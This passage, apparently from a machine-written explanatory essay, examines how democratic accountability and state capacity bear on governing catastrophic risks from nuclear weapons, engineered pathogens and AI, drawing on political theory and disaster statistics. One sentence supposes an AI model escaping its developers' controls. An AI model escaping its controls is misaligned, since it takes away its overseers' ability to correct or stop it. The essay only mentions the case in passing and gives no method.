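# Democratic institutions and state capacity in governing catastrophic technological risk

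## What are democratic institutions and state capacity, and why is catastrophic technology hard to govern?

Nuclear weapons, engineered pathogens and advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could kill very large numbers of people. Governments try to contain the danger with laws, inspectors, courts and official investigations. Their success may depend on whether they answer to their citizens, how well they carry out their own decisions, or both, and scholars disagree about how much each matters. The debate relies on a few terms, mostly from political science.

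A catastrophic risk is the chance of an event that kills or gravely harms people on a national or global scale. An existential risk is the chance of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. A pandemic that killed millions would be catastrophic but not existential, because the survivors could rebuild. A worldwide tyranny that never ended would be existential even if most people survived its founding. Usage varies a little. *Global policymakers and catastrophic risk* (Nathan and Hyams, 2021) uses "global catastrophic risk" for threats to all of humanity or a large part of it, which leaves out most national disasters.

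### Democracy and accountability

A democracy is a country whose citizens choose their government in free elections, with an equal vote. Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), a research project at the University of Gothenburg, scores nearly every country each year with the help of expert coders. Its *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of democracy and two kinds of autocracy. An electoral democracy has free, fair and recurring elections, universal suffrage, winners who really hold power, and enough freedom of speech and association for the contest to be fair. A liberal democracy also has courts and a legislature that can check the executive, and laws that protect everyone's civil liberties equally. An electoral autocracy holds multiparty elections that are not free and fair, and a closed autocracy holds no multiparty elections for its executive.

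By this count, the world had 31 liberal democracies at the end of 2025, home to 7% of its people, along with 56 electoral democracies, 57 electoral autocracies and 35 closed autocracies. The United States, where several of the leading AI companies are based, dropped out of the liberal category that year for the first time in over half a century, although Nord and colleagues mark it as a borderline case that could still belong there. China is a closed autocracy.

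The liberal part of the definition matters for dangerous technology because elections come only every few years, and voters must weigh reactor safety alongside taxes and schools. Between elections, a judge or a legislative committee is more likely than the electorate to resist a single reckless programme.

Such a committee holds officials to account, a term with a stricter meaning here than in everyday speech. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, a 2007 article prompted by complaints about the European Union, Bovens describes accountability as a relationship between an actor, such as a minister or an agency, and a forum, such as a parliament, a court or an audit office. It usually has three stages. First, the actor has to disclose what it did and, particularly after a failure, explain and justify it. The forum can then ask questions and challenge the answers. Finally, the forum passes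 judgement, and the actor may face consequences ranging from a fine or prosecution to resignation or a ruined reputation.

The consequences need not follow, but they must be possible. Bovens argues that without that possibility there is only a non-committal supply of information. Transparency alone is therefore not accountability. A company that voluntarily publishes a safety report has been open, but nobody in particular has the right to question it, and nothing happens if the report is poor. The forum can leave punishment to someone else. Audit offices, for example, mostly expose waste and recommend improvements, and parliament then presses the minister, who presses the agency.

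Accountability in this sense means that people answer for what they have already done. After an existential catastrophe, there may be no forum left to answer to. Bovens allows that accountability also works by anticipation, and for the worst dangers that is the only way it can work. Either people are careful in advance because they may have to answer for their actions later, or the forum judges them on lesser matters, such as skipping an inspection or failing to report a near miss.

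### State capacity

State capacity is a government's ability to carry out its decisions, through skilled staff, money, information and enforcement. Much of the modern discussion goes back to the sociologist Michael Mann's *The autonomous power of the state* (1984), which distinguishes two kinds of state power. Despotic power is rulers' freedom to act without routine negotiation with groups outside the state. Infrastructural power is the ability to reach into society and carry out decisions across the whole territory. A Chinese emperor could in principle do as he liked with any of his subjects, but had trouble reaching those who were far away. A modern democratic government cannot execute opponents at will, but it taxes wages before workers receive them and keeps records on almost everyone.

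State capacity corresponds to infrastructural power, and an unrestrained ruler may have less of it than a restrained one. Mann thought that Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union probably lost some infrastructural reach because of their despotic power, and observed that neither mobilised its society for the Second World War as fully as Britain did. He also argued that capitalist democracies are strong against individuals and marginal groups but feeble against dominant ones, at least by historical standards. Large energy and technology companies are dominant groups, so democracies may not find it easy to restrain them.

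Political scientists have since tried to put numbers on the idea. Hanson and Sigman, in *Leviathan's Latent Dimensions*, a 2021 article, start from Mann's infrastructural power and leave despotic power out, on the ground that it describes the type of regime. They divide capacity into three components:

- extractive capacity, the ability to raise revenue
- coercive capacity, the ability to keep order, defend the borders and enforce the law
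- administrative capacity, the ability to develop policy, deliver services and regulate business

Hanson and Sigman then combined 21 indicators, covering 1960 to 2015, in a statistical model that estimates the underlying quality they share. The model did not converge on separate scores for the three components. States that do well on one tend to do well on the others, so Hanson and Sigman report a single score for each country and year. That score correlates strongly with the quality of a country's statistics (0.83) and of its bureaucracy (0.81), but hardly at all with the number of police officers per head (0.03). One of their checks used an experiment in which other researchers had posted ten undeliverable letters to each of 159 countries and recorded which came back. Each extra point of capacity, on a scale from about −2.3 to 3, was associated with a return rate about 21 percentage points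 higher, after allowing for national income.

Regulatory capacity is the part of state capacity that lets an agency understand, inspect and correct the industry it oversees. It falls within the administrative component, but a national capacity score is a poor measure of it. A country can run an excellent tax office and employ nobody who could find a flaw in a reactor design or test an AI model for dangerous abilities. A missing regulator doesn't prove that a state is weak, because the government may have chosen to leave the industry alone. Hanson and Sigman warn against confusing the inability to act with a decision not to. Even a skilled agency can end up serving the industry instead of the public, which is known as regulatory capture.

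### Four combinations

Democracy and state capacity can vary independently. In *Democracy*, the sociologist Charles Tilly (2007) drew them as the two axes of a chart and sorted regimes into its four corners.

Norway has strong democratic institutions and high state capacity. V-Dem ranks it among the three most democratic countries in the world, and Tilly used it as an example of a high-capacity democracy, where parties and social movements compete with little violence and the state can carry out the policies they win.

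Jamaica is a democracy with a weaker state, so its voters could choose a policy that the state fails to carry out. They can vote a government out, and V-Dem still classes the country as an electoral democracy. But Tilly cites a finding by the monitoring group Freedom House that over five years the authorities had not successfully prosecuted one police officer for an extrajudicial killing, although Jamaica had one of the world's highest rates of police killings.

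Singapore has the reverse combination. V-Dem classes it as an electoral autocracy, while Hanson and Sigman place it among the 25 most capable states in 2015. They find that ranking somewhat reassuring because it suggests that their measure of state capacity is not simply measuring democracy.

Somalia has little democracy or state capacity. V-Dem classifies it as a closed autocracy, it ranks near the bottom on capacity scores, and Tilly chose it to mark the lowest level of state capacity since 1900.

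These placements are rough. Tilly's judgements date from 2006 and the capacity scores stop in 2015, whereas the democracy ratings describe 2025. Tilly also put Belgium and Jamaica in the same corner, so countries that share a corner can still differ widely.

Some combinations of democracy and state capacity are also much more common than others. According to Tilly, low-capacity democracies have been rare throughout history, and most past regimes had neither democracy nor capacity. Dolan's *Autocracies need better adjectives; try using 'rule-compliant'* counts Singapore and the United Arab Emirates among a handful of exceptions to the rule that authoritarian states are weak. If the democracies in a sample are also mostly the capable states, researchers need care to work out whether democracy or capacity saved lives, or whether the two help only in combination. Tilly expected them to interact,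 because a state too weak to protect its citizens' rights cannot sustain a democracy, and an extremely strong one can override what its citizens want.

### What sets catastrophic technology apart

Governments regulate ladders, lorries and medicines tolerably well. Several features of catastrophic technology make the usual methods less reliable.

Prevention is a public good, meaning that everyone benefits from it, including those who paid nothing. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a safety programme costs $10 billion and is worth $100 billion to the world. A country with 5% of the world's people receives roughly $5 billion of the benefit, so it loses $5 billion if it pays alone. Each country therefore has reason to wait for another to act, even though the world would gain ten times the cost. Nathan and Hyams describe a related argument from economics, which treats the danger as an externality,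 a cost of research that no one in the market bears. Part of that cost can come from the knowledge itself, such as a method for making a deadly and infectious pathogen. Some economists and philosophers would shift the cost back onto the researchers through taxes or limits on certain kinds of work, which requires a state able to impose them.

Societies may not survive learning to govern catastrophic technology by trial and error. Much ordinary safety regulation grew out of accidents, as investigators found the cause and officials changed the rules. Between late 2019 and 2020, Nathan and Hyams interviewed 16 people involved in AI or biotechnology policy, including officials of the British government, the US Congress, the United Nations and the European Commission. Several thought that governance of the gravest risks still works this way and improves only after a sizeable disaster. The sample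 was small and recruited largely through personal contacts, so it cannot show how common that opinion is. If they are right, though, this approach will not work for any technology whose first serious failure could leave no chance to correct the rules.

The developers hold most of the knowledge. They ran the tests, and outsiders often depend on them for the results. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, observes that legislatures can delegate power to expert bodies because they can monitor those bodies, assess their work and take the power back. Rost is writing about a hypothetical superintelligent authority that no human could follow, so the point applies to AI companies or reactor builders only by analogy. These developers have a smaller lead over a regulator, and a government can narrow it by hiring. Voters are further behind than regulators. One of the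 political theorist Robert Dahl's criteria for democracy, which Tilly reproduces, is that every member should have an equal and effective chance to learn about the alternatives and their likely consequences. Commercial and military secrecy make that harder.

Catastrophic technology can harm people far outside the borders where a state's infrastructural power mostly ends. A pathogen that escapes from a laboratory in one country can kill people in every other country, who cannot vote out the government that licensed the laboratory or call its officials to a hearing. Everyone's safety may then depend on the least careful state that has the technology.

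Future people have a stake in every decision about extinction, but they cannot vote or hold ministers to account. The proposals that Nathan and Hyams survey include commissioners for future generations, who would prompt lawmakers to consider how legislation affects people not yet born. Such a commissioner can speak for future people but is still accountable to people alive today.

### How small yearly risks add up

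A danger that looks negligible in any one year may not be negligible over a century. If the chance of a catastrophe in a year is p, the chance of getting through that year is 1 − p. The chance of getting through n years in a row is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times, so the chance of at least one catastrophe in that period is

1 − (1 − p)^n

At 0.1% a year, the risk over a century comes to about 9.5%. At 1% a year it is about 63%. (Adding up the yearly figures would give 10% and 100%, which is too high because it double-counts the centuries with more than one bad year.)

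The formula assumes that the risk is the same every year and that each year is independent of the last. Neither assumption is likely to hold exactly. A dangerous technique may spread, safeguards may improve, and an international crisis can raise the risk for several years running. If a risk of 1% a year halved every decade, the total over the century would be about 18%, and later centuries would add almost nothing. With a constant annual risk, however small, a catastrophe becomes almost certain over a long enough period. This difference is part of the argument for durable institutions, because somebody has to keep reducing the risk for decades.

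None of this establishes the value of p, and the historical record is little help. If a technology has a 0.1% risk of catastrophe each year, the chance of 80 years without one is about 92%. At a yearly risk of 1%, it is still about 45%. Eighty years without a catastrophe are therefore only about twice as likely under the lower risk, which is weak evidence for choosing between two estimates that differ tenfold.

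### Evidence from smaller disasters

The historical record is even less informative about human extinction, because anyone able to consult it will find no extinctions, whatever the risk has been. People tend to judge probabilities by how often something has happened, and Nathan and Hyams note that this habit leads them to neglect outcomes in which humanity no longer exists.

Researchers therefore study events that have happened, such as earthquakes, epidemics, reactor accidents, laboratory leaks, air crashes and close calls. They reason that the same human and institutional weaknesses appear at every scale. This reasoning is more convincing for failures than for successes. A regulator that cannot get a plant operator to report a cracked pipe probably cannot get an AI company to report that a model has escaped its controls. Success with the plant operator is weaker evidence, because that report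 is easier to get.

Smaller disasters leave survivors, so a country can do well in the statistics because of its hospitals, rescue services and ability to rebuild, none of which would help after an extinction. Many smaller disasters also recur, so engineers can learn from repeated air crashes, and voters who have lived through a flood know what one is like. Terrorists and hostile states, unlike earthquakes, look for gaps in a defence. Most studies also compare averages across countries, but if a weapon or pathogen could reach everyone, one failure in one country might be enough to cause a catastrophe.

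## Does political theory favour democratic control of catastrophic risks?

Political philosophers have no human extinctions to study, so they argue from what people already know about voters, experts and rulers. They disagree about which kind of government would keep the risk lowest and about who has the right to decide how much risk is acceptable. Someone could believe that a council of experts would be the safest government and still deny that it has the right to decide for everyone else.

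### A case for not insisting on democracy

Porter and Gibbons, in *Existential Risk and Equal Political Liberty*, build their case from the work of a philosopher who defended democracy, John Rawls. Rawls imagined a meeting, the "original position", at which people choose principles of justice for their society without knowing their own place in it, or even which generation they belong to. He argued that they would insist on equal basic liberties, including equal political liberty: one vote each and equal access to public office. Porter and Gibbons count any system with equal and universal suffrage as a democracy. Their argument has four steps:

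1. The people at Rawls's meeting would badly want existential risk reduced.
2. Voter ignorance, voter irrationality and short-termism make it doubtful that democracy always minimises that risk.
3. Some liberal system without equal votes might suffer less from these faults.
4. The people at the meeting therefore have some reason to drop democracy as a requirement of justice and to permit experiments with other systems.

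People who don't know when they will live would not want earlier generations to have gambled with everyone's survival. Porter and Gibbons quote the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate that total existential risk over the next century is about 1 in 6. They think even a tenth of that would alarm a generation that cared only about itself. Rawls also put basic needs ahead of liberties, since people whose needs go unmet can make little use of their freedom.

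The doubts about voters come from general political science. A single vote almost never changes an election, so studying policy takes more effort than it is worth to a voter, and most people stay ignorant. Voters also have little reason to think carefully, because giving up a cherished belief gains them nothing in the election and may lose them friends. Politicians win votes with benefits that people can see soon, and leave the burdens to people who cannot yet vote. Such a system is poorly suited to dealing with most existential risks, which are remote, individually improbable and technically difficult.

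Porter and Gibbons grant that short-sightedness is partly psychological and so affects every kind of government, but they think elections make it worse. Their example of democratic failure, the response to COVID-19, does not isolate the effect of elections. They acknowledge that most existing non-democracies would also have been terribly unprepared for a much deadlier virus.

Two alternatives that might do better are epistocracy, which would give more political power to better-informed citizens, and lottocracy, which would replace elected lawmakers with people chosen by lot, who have no re-election to worry about. Porter and Gibbons don't claim that either would succeed, but they want societies to be free to find out, a position they call political experimentalism. They object to equal votes, but would require every experiment to keep freedom of conscience, fair equality of opportunity and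 the rest of Rawls's principles. China would not qualify, and Singapore probably would not either.

Porter and Gibbons also call their reason significant but not necessarily decisive. They do not try to weigh survival against Rawls's main argument for equal votes, which was that political equality supports citizens' self-respect.

The argument depends heavily on the word "always". Probably no arrangement would always minimise existential risk, so the same reasoning counts against nearly every fixed requirement of justice. For example, a government might contain a dangerous discovery better if it could censor scientists. Porter and Gibbons accept this consequence, and write that if other liberties also hinder the reduction of existential risk, there may be reason to revise those too. They do not estimate how likely a better system is or how much risk it would remove, and the strength of the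 reason must depend on both.

They illustrate their doubt with a man at a racetrack who has no time to study the field and sees one colt limp past with three legs in casts. He has reason to doubt that this colt will win every race, although he knows nothing about the other horses. The point is fair but limited, because the man can decline to bet, whereas a society must have some government, and most of the alternatives have never been tried.

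The experiments could measure only proxies for preventing extinction, such as preparation for ordinary epidemics. They would also have to be reversible, but people who had given up their equal vote would have less power to end them. Porter and Gibbons themselves count permanent, universal oppression as an existential catastrophe, so an experiment that nobody could end might add to the risk it was meant to reduce. Small or temporary trials would be safer, but Porter and Gibbons leave the scale and timing open.

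### Jonas and the well-informed tyrant

The German-born philosopher Hans Jonas went further in *The Imperative of Responsibility* (published in German in 1979). He worried less about sudden nuclear war, which he thought plain fear could help prevent, than about slow ruin from rising production, consumption and population. He doubted that comfortable people would give up their way of life for later generations. Dinneen (2014), in *Hans Jonas's Noble 'Heuristics of Fear'*, quotes his suggestion that an ecological crisis might call for a "well-intentioned, well-informed tyranny possessed of the right insights". Jonas thought a sobered form of Marxism was the most likely candidate because it could inspire people to make sacrifices. He even considered mass deception, on the model of Plato's "noble lie".

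According to Dinneen, the political scientist Kerry Whiteside objects that Jonas compared real democracies with an idealised communist state. Dinneen replies that Jonas did discuss the practical failings of real communist regimes, and that readers have mistaken his warning about tyranny for a recommendation. Jonas held that people should give gloomy forecasts priority over cheerful ones, so that they act in time. Dinneen reads the tyrant as another gloomy forecast, that if people do not cut consumption voluntarily now, someone may force them to later. *Hans Jonas' Vision of Responsible Politics for the Technological Civilization* takes the opposite view, that Jonas's ethics leads to a defence of total government control.

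If Dinneen is right, Jonas gives little support to the case against democracy. On the harsher reading, most of the tyranny's advantages are assumed in its description. A ruler who is by definition well-intentioned, well-informed and right about what to do will outperform a real parliament, but Dinneen himself wonders whether such a tyranny has ever existed.

### Dahl's reply to the guardians

In *Las armas nucleares*, a lecture drawn from his book *Controlling Nuclear Weapons*, Robert Dahl (1985) tested the idea of expert rule on nuclear weapons, the subject where it looks most attractive. He called the idea guardianship, meaning rule by a minority who are supposedly better qualified than the people, and found it in Plato, Confucius and Lenin's doctrine of the party as vanguard. Guardians would need moral understanding, technical knowledge and virtue, by which Dahl meant the will to pursue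 the public good instead of their own.

Dahl argued that nuclear strategy is full of questions that training in physics or warfare cannot answer, such as whether a state may threaten an act that it would be monstrous to carry out, what purpose firing back serves if enemy missiles have already been launched, and whether surrender at some point becomes better than fighting on. He saw no reason to think that the officials who set nuclear policy were specially qualified to answer these questions, and he suspected that their training could dull their moral sense.

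He offered a choice between two strategies. The first gives a substantial chance of avoiding nuclear war indefinitely, but if war comes anyway, it kills almost every American. The second is considerably less likely to prevent war, but the war would kill about a quarter of the population. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of war is 10% under the first strategy and 40% under the second. Expected deaths are then about 10% of the population under both (0.10 × 100% and 0.40 × 25%). Someone who most wants to avoid any war will choose the first strategy, and someone who most wants the nation to survive will choose the second. Experts can help estimate the probabilities, but they have no special authority over the choice.

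Dahl thought experts were unreliable even on technical questions. American planners put several independently aimed warheads on each missile, although critics using little more than common sense warned that the Soviet Union would do the same. It did, and arms control became harder. As late as 1982, the warning centre of the North American air defence command had no reliable emergency power supply. Dahl also cited experiments in which people chose between saving 200 of 600 patients for certain and taking a one-in-three chance of saving them all. Most took the certain option. When the researchers reworded the same choice, most took the gamble, and sophisticated respondents switched as readily as naive ones.

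These arguments allow for expert advice, and even for expert agencies whose power a legislature can take back. Guardians, by contrast, would hold power permanently, and the people could remove them only by revolution. Dahl also compared real and ideal governments separately. Among real governments, he called an imperfect democracy a misfortune and an imperfect authoritarian regime abominable. Among ideal ones, he preferred democracy because everyone, not just the guardians, would share the freedom to make the laws they live under.

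His historical evidence comes mostly from authoritarian regimes, though, so it counts less against an epistocracy with free courts and a free press. He also argued that a people allowed to make mistakes can learn from them, but a catastrophic mistake may leave no chance to learn. And he did not think existing democracies controlled these weapons well. In 1953 he wrote that democratic processes "do not operate effectively with respect to atomic energy policy" (reprinted in Arms Control Wonk, 2016). Overall, he argues more convincingly against guardians than for voters' ability to choose wisely.

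In *The democracy and substantive justice*, Shaveko argues against Dahl that governing takes virtues and skills that some people inevitably have more of than others, which puts the moral basis of universal suffrage in doubt. It is hard to deny that some people are better qualified, but somebody still has to identify them and remove those who turn out badly, and Dahl complained that no regime had found a satisfactory way to do so.

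### Can a crowd know more than its members?

Some defenders of democracy think the people would decide well. In *Democratic Reason* (2013), the political theorist Hélène Landemore argues that because different people notice different things, a large and varied group can pool more knowledge than a small body of experts, even if every expert knows more than every ordinary member. Porter and Gibbons answer this argument and two related ones, based on the arithmetic of majority voting and on voters' ability to take cues from people who know more.

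Condorcet's jury theorem shows how a larger group of voters magnifies its members' tendency to be right or wrong. Suppose voters are choosing between two options, and each has an independent 55% chance of picking the right one. A majority of 101 such voters will be right about 84% of the time, and a majority of 1,001 about 99.9% of the time. If each voter has only a 45% chance, the majorities will be right about 16% and 0.1% of the time.

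Porter and Gibbons think the tendency is probably wrong on many important issues, and that the right answer is often not on the ballot. Similarly, they argue that a diverse group outperforms experts only if its members have some minimum level of competence. Voters can take cues from a party or a newspaper, but parties pander and news outlets mislead, and choosing a reliable guide takes effort that ignorant voters have already chosen not to make.

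These answers rebut the claim that a crowd is wise whatever its members know, but they do less to show that experts would be wiser. If existential risk is hardly ever on the ballot, voters seldom force a government to adopt a bad policy on it. They only fail to reward a good one, so the government is still free to listen to specialists.

LSE's *Democracy or Decision-Making by Experts?* raises a different objection. If there is a right decision that people can know without a vote, why not let those who know it decide? A democrat can reply that people may agree that a right answer exists but disagree about who has it. When a danger has never materialised, they have no record of successful forecasts to show them whom to trust.

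Defenders of democracy can also point out that existing democracies are richer and less prone to famine than existing non-democracies. Porter and Gibbons reply that many scholars credit liberal institutions, rather than elections, for this success. They add that most of today's non-democracies are authoritarian, so the comparison doesn't show that democracies would do better than a liberal system without equal votes. They also cite the political scientist Stefan Wurster, who found that any advantage democracies had on environmental problems was at best limited to local or technically easy ones.

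Both replies are fair, but in making them, Porter and Gibbons compare what democracy has done with what its rivals might do. They also assume that courts, a free press and civil liberties would survive if some citizens had less voting power than others. Dahl, following John Stuart Mill, doubted that people's rights are safe unless they have the power to defend them. Modern experience of liberal government without equal suffrage is too limited to settle the matter.

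### Could democracy be repaired instead?

A democrat might accept the whole diagnosis and propose a treatment. Porter and Gibbons consider six:

- constitutional clauses that protect future generations
- ombudsmen to enforce those clauses
- quotas for young legislators
- extra voting weight for the young
- legislative chambers chosen by lot
- chambers with a specific mandate to represent the young and, through them, future people

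They expect the clauses and ombudsmen to make governments care more about the future without making them understand it, so governments might plan for the long term as ignorantly as they now plan for the short term. Youth quotas and weighted votes have the same weakness. Porter and Gibbons rightly say that these measures also breach equal political liberty, so a defender of equal votes cannot rely on them.

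They find chambers chosen by lot harder to argue against. They concede that such bodies might counteract ignorance and irrationality best, because the members would hear experts and deliberate at length. They first object that the proposals give these chambers limited, mostly advisory powers. A constitution could give them more, however. They then suggest that a chamber that screened out especially ignorant and irrational people might do better still.

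It might, but whoever wrote the entrance test would gain considerable control over who governs. Southern US states used literacy tests for decades to keep Black citizens from voting. Porter and Gibbons would allow only political inequalities that benefit everyone, including those who lose influence, but they do not explain how people with less influence would enforce this safeguard.

Part of the dispute is over words, since Porter and Gibbons list lottocracy among the non-democratic systems worth trying but random chambers among the democratic reforms. A country that added a powerful chamber chosen by lot to its elected parliament would satisfy many people on both sides. Their answers do show that no known reform guarantees the lowest possible risk, but neither does any known alternative to democracy. A country that wants to reduce the risk therefore has little reason to give up equal votes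 before trying the reforms.

### Consent and the power to launch

People might have a right to a say in decisions that endanger them, even if experts would decide better. The Loop's *The democratic cost of nuclear weapons* says that starting a nuclear war is probably the most consequential single decision a state can make, and argues that anyone who cares about democracy cannot exempt it from popular rule.

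If nuclear policy required individual consent, as surgery does, every person on Earth would have a veto and no policy could pass. Supporters of deterrence would veto even disarmament, because they believe that giving up the weapons unilaterally would make war more likely. A vote is more practical, but the losing side still bears the risk.

National votes also leave out most of the people in danger. *The Arsenal and the Ballot Box* concludes that no single state can govern nuclear weapons democratically, because foreigners whom the weapons would affect have no voice in its decisions. The principle that everyone affected should have a voice supports international control or abolition more than it supports national elections.

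Even a nuclear state's own voters may have little control over the use of its weapons. In the United States, the president can order a nuclear launch without anyone else's consent. Richard Nixon boasted that he could pick up the telephone and, 25 minutes later, 70 million people would be dead. In *Thermonuclear Monarchy* (2014), Elaine Scarry, a Harvard professor of literature, argued that this arrangement violates the US constitution, which gives Congress the power to declare war, and breaks the social contract between a government and its people.

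The presidential briefcase that goes with this authority has inspired little confidence. Dahl quoted the official who looked after it from the Johnson administration to Carter's. The official said that each new president received one memorandum about its contents before taking office and no further briefing when the contents changed. No president could open the case, because only aides and the head of the White House military office had the combination. The president has not always held the authority alone, either. Harvard Magazine's *Nuclear weapons are incompatible with the U.S. constitution and democracy* (2014) reports that Eisenhower allowed certain commanders to launch a strike if he could not be reached.

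Both the constitutional complaint and a reply to it predate Scarry's book. *Nuclear Weapons Policy* (1982), a law review article, accepts that Congress's war power limits what a president may do before hostilities begin. But it argues that this limit applies to every weapon and has no special significance for nuclear ones, though it may carry greater moral force there. If so, the constitution forbids a president to start a war alone with any weapon, but the war power gives Congress no separate veto over nuclear weapons once a war has begun.

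The usual defence of sole authority to launch nuclear weapons is speed, which is a good reason to let one person answer an attack that is minutes away but a poor reason to let that person strike first. Harvard Magazine reports that Eisenhower considered using nuclear weapons over the Taiwan Strait in 1954 and over Berlin in 1959. Both crises lasted for months, so Congress had time to debate them.

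The US president's sole authority to launch nuclear weapons suggests that elections are not a sufficient safeguard. The president is elected, but no court or committee has to agree before a launch, and a democracy created this arrangement and has kept it for decades. Scarry's argument is therefore mainly about checks on the executive, which are the liberal part of liberal democracy. It gives a strong reason to require a second decision-maker for a first strike, but it cannot show that Congress would choose more prudently than a president.

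### Whose idea of catastrophe?

People have to decide what counts as an existential risk before anyone can vote on one. Cremer and Kemp (2024) argue in *Democratising Risk* that a small and unusual group has decided this for everyone. They call the group's outlook the techno-utopian approach and identify three beliefs in it. Transhumanism is the view that forms of life beyond the present human one are worth exploring. Total utilitarianism is the view that the right action produces the most total well-being, so a larger population of happy people is better. Strong longtermism is the view that, in some decisions, effects on the far future should outweigh everything else.

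These beliefs affect how the field defines existential catastrophe. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who did much to found the field, included any permanent failure to reach technological maturity. By that definition, a billion years of fair, sustainable human life without major new technology would be an existential catastrophe, as would extinction in a nuclear war next year. Cremer and Kemp doubt that many people would put these in the same category. They also claim that few people hold the whole set of beliefs, citing a survey in which 23.6% of philosophers identified with consequentialism, which includes utilitarianism, and a 2007 survey of 760 members of a transhumanist association, 90% of them men. But they admit that nobody knows how many people in the wider population would accept transhumanist ideas, so their claim is a plausible guess.

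A view held by few people can still be right, and opponents of slavery were once a small minority. Cremer and Kemp concede that representativeness has no bearing on whether the philosophy is correct. They object to relying on one unrepresentative outlook when nobody knows which moral theory is true, particularly now that its supporters advise governments. The choice of outlook affects policy, since someone who regards technological stagnation as a catastrophe will want to build advanced AI carefully, while someone who does not may prefer to delay or stop it.

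Cremer and Kemp first posted the paper in December 2021, and it had a mixed reception on the online forum of effective altruism, a movement whose donors fund much of this research. In a forum post, *Democratising Risk—or how EA deals with critics*, Cremer (2021) wrote that some senior scholars had tried to prevent publication for fear of offending funders. Several funders replied that they welcomed such criticism. A commenter called Rubi objected that the paper contained more assertion than argument, passed over the best-known counterarguments, and ignored the difficulty of including future generations in a democratic process. Cremer answered that the paper was meant to expose open questions rather than settle them.

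Rubi's point is serious because future people cannot vote, but total utilitarians have no mandate from them either. Cremer and Kemp suggest separating the study of how humanity might die out from the ethics of which futures are worth having. Almost everyone agrees that extinction would be bad, so scientists can estimate its probability without first choosing a moral philosophy. People disagree much more about what else would ruin humanity's prospects, so a small group of experts has a weaker claim to decide that for everyone else.

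## Do democracies protect their people from disasters better than autocracies?

Famines, earthquakes, floods and epidemics have struck often enough under every kind of government that researchers can compare the damage. Much of this research grew out of a claim about famine.

### Famine and the free press

The economist Amartya Sen (1999), in *Democracy as a Universal Value*, wrote that "no substantial famine has ever occurred in any independent and democratic country" where the press was reasonably free. The famines he listed happened in colonies, such as British India, or under dictatorships, such as the Soviet Union in the 1930s and North Korea in the 1990s.

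His explanation is about incentives. Famines kill people who are too poor to buy food, and a government can save them by giving them an income, for example through paid public works. Even poor countries can afford this, so the outcome depends on whether rulers make the effort. Rulers do not starve in a famine, but in a democracy newspapers report the hunger, the opposition blames the government, and voters may remove it.

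Sen contrasted China with India. Nearly 30 million people died in the Chinese famine of 1958–61, during the Great Leap Forward, Mao Zedong's drive to transform the economy. The government kept its disastrous policies for three years, and China had no opposition parties, free newspapers or contested elections through which people could challenge them. India was in many ways doing worse economically, but Sen dated its last famine to 1943, four years before independence.

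*Democracy, News Media, and Famine Prevention* (Myhrvold-Hanssen, 2003) challenges Sen's claim with the case of Bihar, an Indian state with a disputed famine in 1966–67. Whether Bihar is an exception depends partly on how severe a famine must be to count as "substantial". Zimbabwe shows that "democracy" is also open to interpretation. Sen praised the country for feeding its people in the early 1980s. By 2005, when Crooked Timber published *Sen on famines and democracy*, Robert Mugabe's government was harassing journalists and holding corrupt elections, yet the opposition had nearly won the presidency. If a famine had followed, a defender of Sen could have said that Zimbabwe was not really a democracy. Such flexible terms make the claim hard to refute, so the lack of accepted counterexamples is weaker evidence for it than it seems.

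Evidence from within one country avoids some of the argument over how to label countries. The economists Timothy Besley and Robin Burgess found that Indian state governments respond better to disasters where people have more access to information and elections hold politicians more accountable, as Quiroz Flores and Smith (2012) report in *Leader Survival and Natural Disasters*. This supports Sen's mechanism, which needs both a free press and elections. The finding cannot settle the dispute with Porter and Gibbons, who would keep the free press but experiment with unequal votes.

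### Death tolls and leaders' careers

A government that has done nothing about a famine can still change course, because famines develop over months. An earthquake is over in minutes, so survival depends on building codes, inspections and shelters paid for years earlier.

*The Death Toll from Natural Disasters* (Kahn, 2005) compared 73 countries between 1980 and 2002. Richer countries had as many disasters as poorer ones, but fewer of their people died. Democracies and countries with better institutions also had fewer deaths. Later researchers often focused on earthquakes, because seismologists measure their strength objectively and the same fault line can run through countries with very different governments. They too found fewer deaths in democracies.

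Quiroz Flores and Smith attribute the difference to how many supporters a leader needs. A dictator who relies on a small circle of officers and officials can buy their loyalty with money and contracts, but a leader who needs millions of votes cannot pay each voter enough and does better by providing things everyone uses, such as flood defences. Their data on protests and changes of leader fit this account. In democracies, a disaster alone has little effect on whether a leader stays in office, but a high death toll brings protests and shortens the leader's time in power. In autocracies, the death toll hardly matters. Disasters can still threaten an autocrat, because they crowd angry survivors into camps, where they can organise more easily, and may weaken the forces that would suppress protests.

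Autocrats may therefore also have reasons to prepare for disasters. The political scientist Jennifer Bussell argues that ruling elites prepare for a hazard when past disasters have been severe and a strong opposition could exploit the next one. How well they prepare then depends on the state's capacity. On this view, leaders prepare because they fear losing power, and elections are a regular source of that fear but not the only one.

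The statistical evidence that democracies protect people better is more mixed than the early studies suggest. Tol (2021), in *State capacity and vulnerability to natural disasters*, reviewed dozens of studies. Seven found less harm in more democratic societies, though two of those dealt with ancient societies. In Tol's own analysis, however, democracies recorded more disasters than other countries of similar wealth, with weak evidence that the disasters affected more people. Some of Tol's results also showed that countries that raised more tax, a measure of state capacity, were better at preventing extreme events from doing harm.

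Part of the conflict may come from the data. Most of these studies use EM-DAT, an international database that lists an event only if it killed at least 10 people, affected at least 100, or led to a state of emergency or an appeal for foreign help. If a country's dikes hold during a storm, that success never enters the database, and only the country's failures count towards its average. Governments can also keep a disaster out of the database by hiding it, so democracies may record more disasters partly because they hide fewer.

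### When more democracy goes with more victims

Democracy might also help only in some countries. Ahlbom Persson and Povitkina (2017), in *Gimme Shelter*, treat disaster protection as a matter of demand and supply. Elections and a free press let people demand protection, but a competent and honest administration has to supply the protection. For instance, even if a parliament passes a strict building code, a bribed inspector can still approve an unsafe school.

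The 2016 working paper by Ahlbom and Povitkina gives the full calculation. It covers 125 countries and 1,958 country-years (a country-year is one country in one year). The outcome is the average number of people affected per disaster. EM-DAT counts people as affected if they needed urgent help such as food, water, shelter or medical care. Democracy (D) and institutional quality (Q) are both scored from 0 to 10. D is an index that combines free elections with equality between social groups. Q covers corruption, law and order, and the bureaucracy, so it is close to what this field calls administrative capacity.

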